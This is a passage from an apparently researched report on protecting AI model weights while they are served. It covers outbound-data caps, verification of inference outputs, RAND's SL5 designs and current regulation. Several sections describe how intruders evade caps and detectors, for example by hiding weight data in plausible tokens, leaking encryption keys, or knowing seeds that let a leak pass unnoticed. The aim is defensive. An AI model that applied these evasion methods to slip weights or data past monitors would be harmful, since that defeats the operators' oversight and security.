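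Smaller files are also easier to steal. Greenblatt later became less optimistic about caps because developers, particularly OpenAI, had begun releasing smaller models. Adapters are smaller still, and Rinberg calculates that a thief could send out a 100 MB adapter in 2.4 hours from a site that normally sends 1 GB a day. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes, the size of eight tokens, so a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from a poorly guarded backup can get the key past almost any cap.

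Thieves already get around limits on file size. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, part of a catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how the group LuminousMoth split stolen archives to get under a 5 MB limit. The cap therefore has to count everything that leaves over days and months. A patient thief may still get the whole model, but if the theft takes a year, the model may be out of date by then. The delay protects the developer's commercial lead better than it protects the public, since an old model without its safeguards can still be dangerous.

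Images and video need far more bandwidth than text. If each image is 1 MB, a service that sends a million images a day sends 1 TB a day. An operator could put image generation on separate machines with their own cap, so that the text model's cap can stay low.

Some large transfers are legitimate, because complete copies of the model must move between sites when a developer releases an update or opens a new region. An intruder who can trigger such a transfer, or change its destination, doesn't need to break the cap. The operator can reduce this risk by sending new models from a separate storage system, so that serving machines never have to send weights. But an intruder might still move the weights over the fast internal network to a machine with a looser limit, such as one that makes backups.

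A cap does not stop a technician from walking out with a drive, and it depends on trusting whoever runs the network. A cloud company or an on-premises customer that wanted the weights could raise the limit or connect another cable. Greenblatt still considers limiting thieves to physical methods a big win. It is one against distant attackers, but much less so against an operator's own staff.

Greenblatt also notes that an intruder could leave the weights where they are and use the hacked servers to run the model without monitoring. The operator can stop this by removing the intruder.

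### Checking the answers

Even a strict cap must let answers through, and an intruder who controls the inference engine can hide stolen data in ordinary-looking text. Karvonen's early idea was to block improbable text, but a skilled thief can hide data in text that looks likely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test that checks whether the model would have given that answer. Co-author Keri Warr works at Anthropic.

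The test works because a language model's randomness is repeatable. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the engine picks one using random numbers that it calculates from a starting value, the seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, another server should pick nearly the same tokens. The check has three steps:

1. A server between the engine and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
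2. An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verification server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens in one pass, as in prefill. The server also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

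Honest servers also produce some mismatches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with batch size. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. The model continued in two different ways at about 5% of the points in the resulting text.

The check therefore scores how plausible each token is for that seed, allowing for small rounding errors. It treats an implausible token as most serious if the token is also outside the model's top few candidates. A thief limited to eight candidates can send at most 3 bits per token, compared with about 17 if they can choose any token.

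The researchers measured how many tokens the check would accept at each position, using 500 prompts per model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry stolen data. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. This is a calculated minimum, and a real thief would probably take longer.

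The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% of tokens in one place and 0.01% in another. For 500-token answers, the first rate means five false alarms per answer and the second means one in every 20 answers.

Rinberg and colleagues also rely on several assumptions:

- The intruder hasn't compromised the verification server.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the server will check, or choose the random seeds.
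- Data can't leave by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so the check adds another machine to guard. But it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so its cap on outgoing data can be extremely low. The logs contain customers' prompts, so a service that promises not to keep prompts, or hides them from the developer, can't easily use this design.

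### A test of the alarm

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 scoring rule as an automatic alarm that goes off at the first token in the most serious category. On four models, the alarm went off for at least 98% of the honest series of 250 answers. It also missed every simulated leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because the intruder could stay within the model's top candidates. The 2025 paper didn't propose this use and left operators to decide how to combine scores.

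The new method measures how often an honest server produces mismatches and how large they are. It then adds up the evidence across answers and raises an alarm when the total is too large to have plausibly come from an honest server. If conditions stay the same, the chance that it will ever raise a false alarm is at most 1%. In tests, it caught every simulated leak by an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

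An intruder who knows the seed can imitate honest mismatches, and detection then varied by model. The method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, but never caught one of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B's honest mismatches were larger and more frequent, which made the leak easier to hide.

The method also requires measuring a server's normal errors while the server is known to be clean. A change of model, chips or software may require new measurements, which is inconvenient because inference engines change often.

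At 0.030 bits per token, a hundred servers generating a combined million tokens per second would take more than eight years to leak 1 TB. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 ordinary answers.

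## What would serving secure against a state attacker require?

Limits on outgoing data and checks on answers work best against a thief who has to steal the weights over the network. An intelligence service may instead recruit a technician, tamper with equipment before delivery or exploit software flaws that nobody else has found. In 2024, RAND judged that standard products and ordinary industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

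In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) asked whether serving could continue at all at SL5. Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### A sealed device for the weights

RAND's 2024 benchmark proposes two ways to keep weights at SL5. Training and most research would take place on a completely isolated network. Serving, whether to the public, to the developer's own staff or at a customer's site, would use a new kind of device.

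The device RAND describes is based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that holds encryption keys and uses them without revealing them. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities keep their most important keys in such boxes. RAND's version would hold the whole AI model and accept only requests for answers and for limited fine-tuning. Its circuits would enforce these limits, whereas in current confidential computing the weights stay secret only if the approved software behaves properly.

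RAND knew of no such device in 2024. A large model would need many of them, exchanging data fast enough to act as one replica. RAND left open whether one device should be able to copy its weights to another when traffic grows. It also asked for the device's case to meet "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels. RAND recommended that developers get specialist advice on the case from national security agencies.

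Several other SL5 measures affect serving. The time a computation takes must not depend on the values of the weights, so that an attacker can't learn about them from response times. All outside connections go through simple special-purpose chips that can't run arbitrary programs. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of defence, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

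These requirements rule out most of today's serving arrangements. At SL4 and above, no third party may have access to the weights or to the protected area around them, and the developer's machines need at least a dedicated room. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service couldn't meet the SL4 conditions, although a specially tailored one might be able to.

### A data centre built only for serving

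RAND's 2026 report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, applies strict separation to a whole facility. It divides the system into partitions and connects them with one-way links called data diodes. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software flaw can make it carry data backwards.

Serving requires data to travel both ways, so it needs at least one link in and another out. A request could pass through such a site like this:

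1. A gateway outside the protected area checks the customer's account and rewrites the request in a simple, fixed format.
2. The inbound diode carries the request inside. The receiver can't confirm that it arrived, so the gateway sends extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.
3. A small checking component rejects anything that isn't in the fixed format.
4. The accelerators, which hold the plaintext weights, compute the answer.
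5. A second component limits the answer's length and rate, and the outbound diode carries it to the gateway.

If an attacker found a flaw in the inference engine and hid an exploit in a prompt, the attacker's code might still run beside the weights, as the NEAR AI intruder's code ran beside customers' requests. But it couldn't connect to the attacker's server. It could send data out only through the answer path, so the component in step 5 matters most.

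RAND wants designers to verify such components formally, which means proving mathematically that each one meets its specification. This is practical only for small designs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code (a tiny fraction of Linux's size). The work took about 20 person-years. RAND therefore wants designers to give each component only the features it needs and to plan it from the initial concept down to the circuits.

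A proof applies only to the version the designers checked, which is one reason to keep the software fixed. It also can't correct a bad specification. If the specification allows long answers at a high rate, a verified component will still let a thief use all of that capacity.

The constraints that RAND acknowledges, such as fixed software and restricted access, also make these facilities expensive to run. The operator would have to forgo the frequent engine updates that make ordinary serving cheaper, and would need more accelerators to handle the same traffic. It would also need more spares, because a technician couldn't simply walk in and replace a failed chip.

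RAND recommends the facilities for pilot projects, national security and emergency response. It considers the technology proven and claims that operators can build such sites today, in the sense that they need no scientific breakthrough. Operators still need to do detailed design and prototyping, which RAND urges them to begin.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its technical side includes about 100 people from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

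The draft largely avoids the problem of serving the public. The Task Force expects the draft's main user to be a developer whose models do AI research, because it thinks developers will eventually earn more by using such models for internal research than by selling them to customers. The draft's SL5 network therefore has no public components and no connection to any outside network.

Each Weight Enclave, the isolated area that holds the plaintext weights, has to fit inside one facility. A developer may build several but may not connect them directly over a network. A new model would be too large for the permitted links, so couriers would have to carry it to each site on encrypted drives. If demand surged in one region, the developer could start replicas in another within minutes only if the second site already had the weights.

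The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding blocks radio signals from electronic equipment. Staff may not bring in wireless devices. Two people with the highest of the standard's five clearances must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else, including suppliers' technicians. This directly addresses the worry about insiders at an operator, but it would be hard to impose on dozens of rented sites.

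The Task Force is unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but asks whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance.

The draft requires accelerators that can keep the host out of their memory without help from the host's processor, and that resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips meet neither requirement. New hardware protections take years to develop, so developers have to negotiate them with chip makers long before they need them.

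This is hard to reconcile with RAND's claim that SL5 serving sites are possible now. Both can be right only if the building and its one-way links make up for the protections the chips lack. That is plausible for a small site with few visitors, but less so as the number of sites and technicians grows.

The draft also treats incoming data as a threat. It requires software to screen everything a model might read, including prompts, and people to review what the software flags as suspicious. DeepSeek generated 168 billion output tokens a day in February 2025. If each answer were 500 tokens long, that would mean about 336 million prompts a day, and if the software flagged one in 1,000, reviewers would face 336,000 a day. The draft allows them to check only a sample, but delaying a prompt for review by even a few minutes would be unacceptable in an ordinary chat service. Thiergart and colleagues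 also concede that the best available screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers.

### How much traffic could a hardened site carry?

RAND's 2024 benchmarks include two limits on outgoing data that allow a rough estimate. At SL4, RAND suggests that hardware limit a protected system's yearly output to a small fraction of the weights' size, such as 5%. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the completely isolated network. RAND didn't intend that network for public serving, but the limit gives an idea of how little data RAND considered safe to release.

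The table assumes a 1 TB model and four bytes per token.

| Outgoing data | Tokens per second | 500-token answers per day | Time to send out 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB a year (RAND's SL4 example) | About 400 | About 68,000 | 20 years |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's SL5 isolated network) | About 4,800 | About 830,000 | 20 months |
| 672 GB a day (DeepSeek's output in February 2025) | About 1.9 million | 336 million | 1.5 days |

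A busy server in the earlier examples generated 10,000 tokens per second, so the SL5 limit would allow about half of one server's output, and the SL4 example only 4%. The SL4 figure is oddly stricter than the SL5 one for a model of this size, and RAND says that setting that figure accurately needs more research. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

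An operator could fit more work under the same limit. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before the answer leaves the enclave. If a model writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning for every 500-token answer, this cuts the outgoing data by 90%, and about five busy servers could then run within the SL5 limit. Compressing the answers would reduce the data further.

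Even so, the site would suit work in which each answer is valuable. If 10,000 government analysts each asked 50 questions a day, the 500,000 daily answers would fit within the 50 GB monthly limit, but the output of a consumer chat service with millions of users would not. Image generation would reach the limit much sooner, after only 50,000 images a month at 1 MB each.

AI agents fit this setup especially poorly. An agent that searches the web or edits a customer's files sends out an instruction, waits for the result and then sends another, perhaps hundreds of times for one task. Each instruction would use some of the outgoing data limit, and each result would have to pass the checks on incoming data. The site could run some tools inside the protected area, but every tool would add software to verify.

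### Serving models in tiers

A developer could serve its most dangerous models from a few hardened sites and everything else from the wider fleet. The SL5 draft already contains a simple version of this: lower-risk models run outside the Weight Enclaves. A capable model inside an enclave could write a high-level plan for an experiment and a weaker model outside could carry it out, so only the plan would need to leave the enclave.

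Tiers would also help limit the cost of security. RAND expects costs to rise significantly with each level, and its SL4 benchmark includes a security team of about 100 people. Two sites can share such a team more easily than 50 can, and each new site needs its own guards, shielding and inspections.

Choosing a location would also become easier. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that some American states are considering bans on new data centres, while some other countries attract them with plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies. A developer could accept those offers for its ordinary models and keep the most sensitive weights in a country whose government it trusts, and customers would hardly notice the distance.

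The main obstacle is commercial, because the most capable model, which may also be the most dangerous, is likely to be the one customers most want. A developer that confined it to hardened sites would lose much of its revenue to any competitor that didn't. The pressure to put a model in the lower tier would be strongest just after its release, when it is most valuable to a thief.

Sorting mistakes would also be hard to correct. Suppose a developer puts a model on 1,000 ordinary servers and discovers three months later that it can help design a biological weapon. Moving the model to a hardened site would protect it against later theft, but would do nothing about copies already stolen. Testing before release is therefore part of security, and a developer in doubt should start with the higher tier. Moving a model to a lower tier later is much safer, for instance once openly available models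 have caught up with it.

Distillation creates another gap. A smaller model distilled from a dangerous one may keep some of its dangerous abilities, so putting it on the ordinary fleet could expose them there even if the original weights stay on the more secure tier. The developer would have to test the smaller model separately instead of assuming that its size makes it safe.

### What the rules require

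No major rule yet requires developers to serve models at SL5. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, including the machines that serve them. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

The Code is the most specific about served weights. Developers that sign it must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, so the duty continues while the model is being served. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They should use confidential computing where appropriate. The Code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

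The Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights. It has no special category for cloud companies, but its limits on who may enter a data centre also apply to their buildings. Each developer defines which attackers it aims to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the Code doesn't explicitly require protection against the most capable states.

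California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and sets no minimum level of security. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. This duty applies whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer hasn't published the weights, which would include those of a closed model that the public can already use. But it could also cover only models that are not yet on the market.

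SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft might therefore not have to report it to the state if it had not harmed anyone. The European Code requires a first report of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

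IAPS recommends that the United States include AI data centres in a planned federal rule on reporting cyberattacks, or make reporting a condition of government contracts.

Developers' own frameworks are more specific about the attacker. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, and two Anthropic employees interpreted that group to include insiders at cloud companies. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Neither level is meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders.

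Regulators also lack a common standard for checking these promises. The Foundation for American Innovation found that widely used security standards don't treat model weights as a distinct kind of critical data and have no agreed terms for describing their theft. It recommends adapting an existing set of NIST controls, as the SL5 Task Force did in its draft. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on that draft, an SL3 standard from RAND and a government AI centre's framework for AI data centres.
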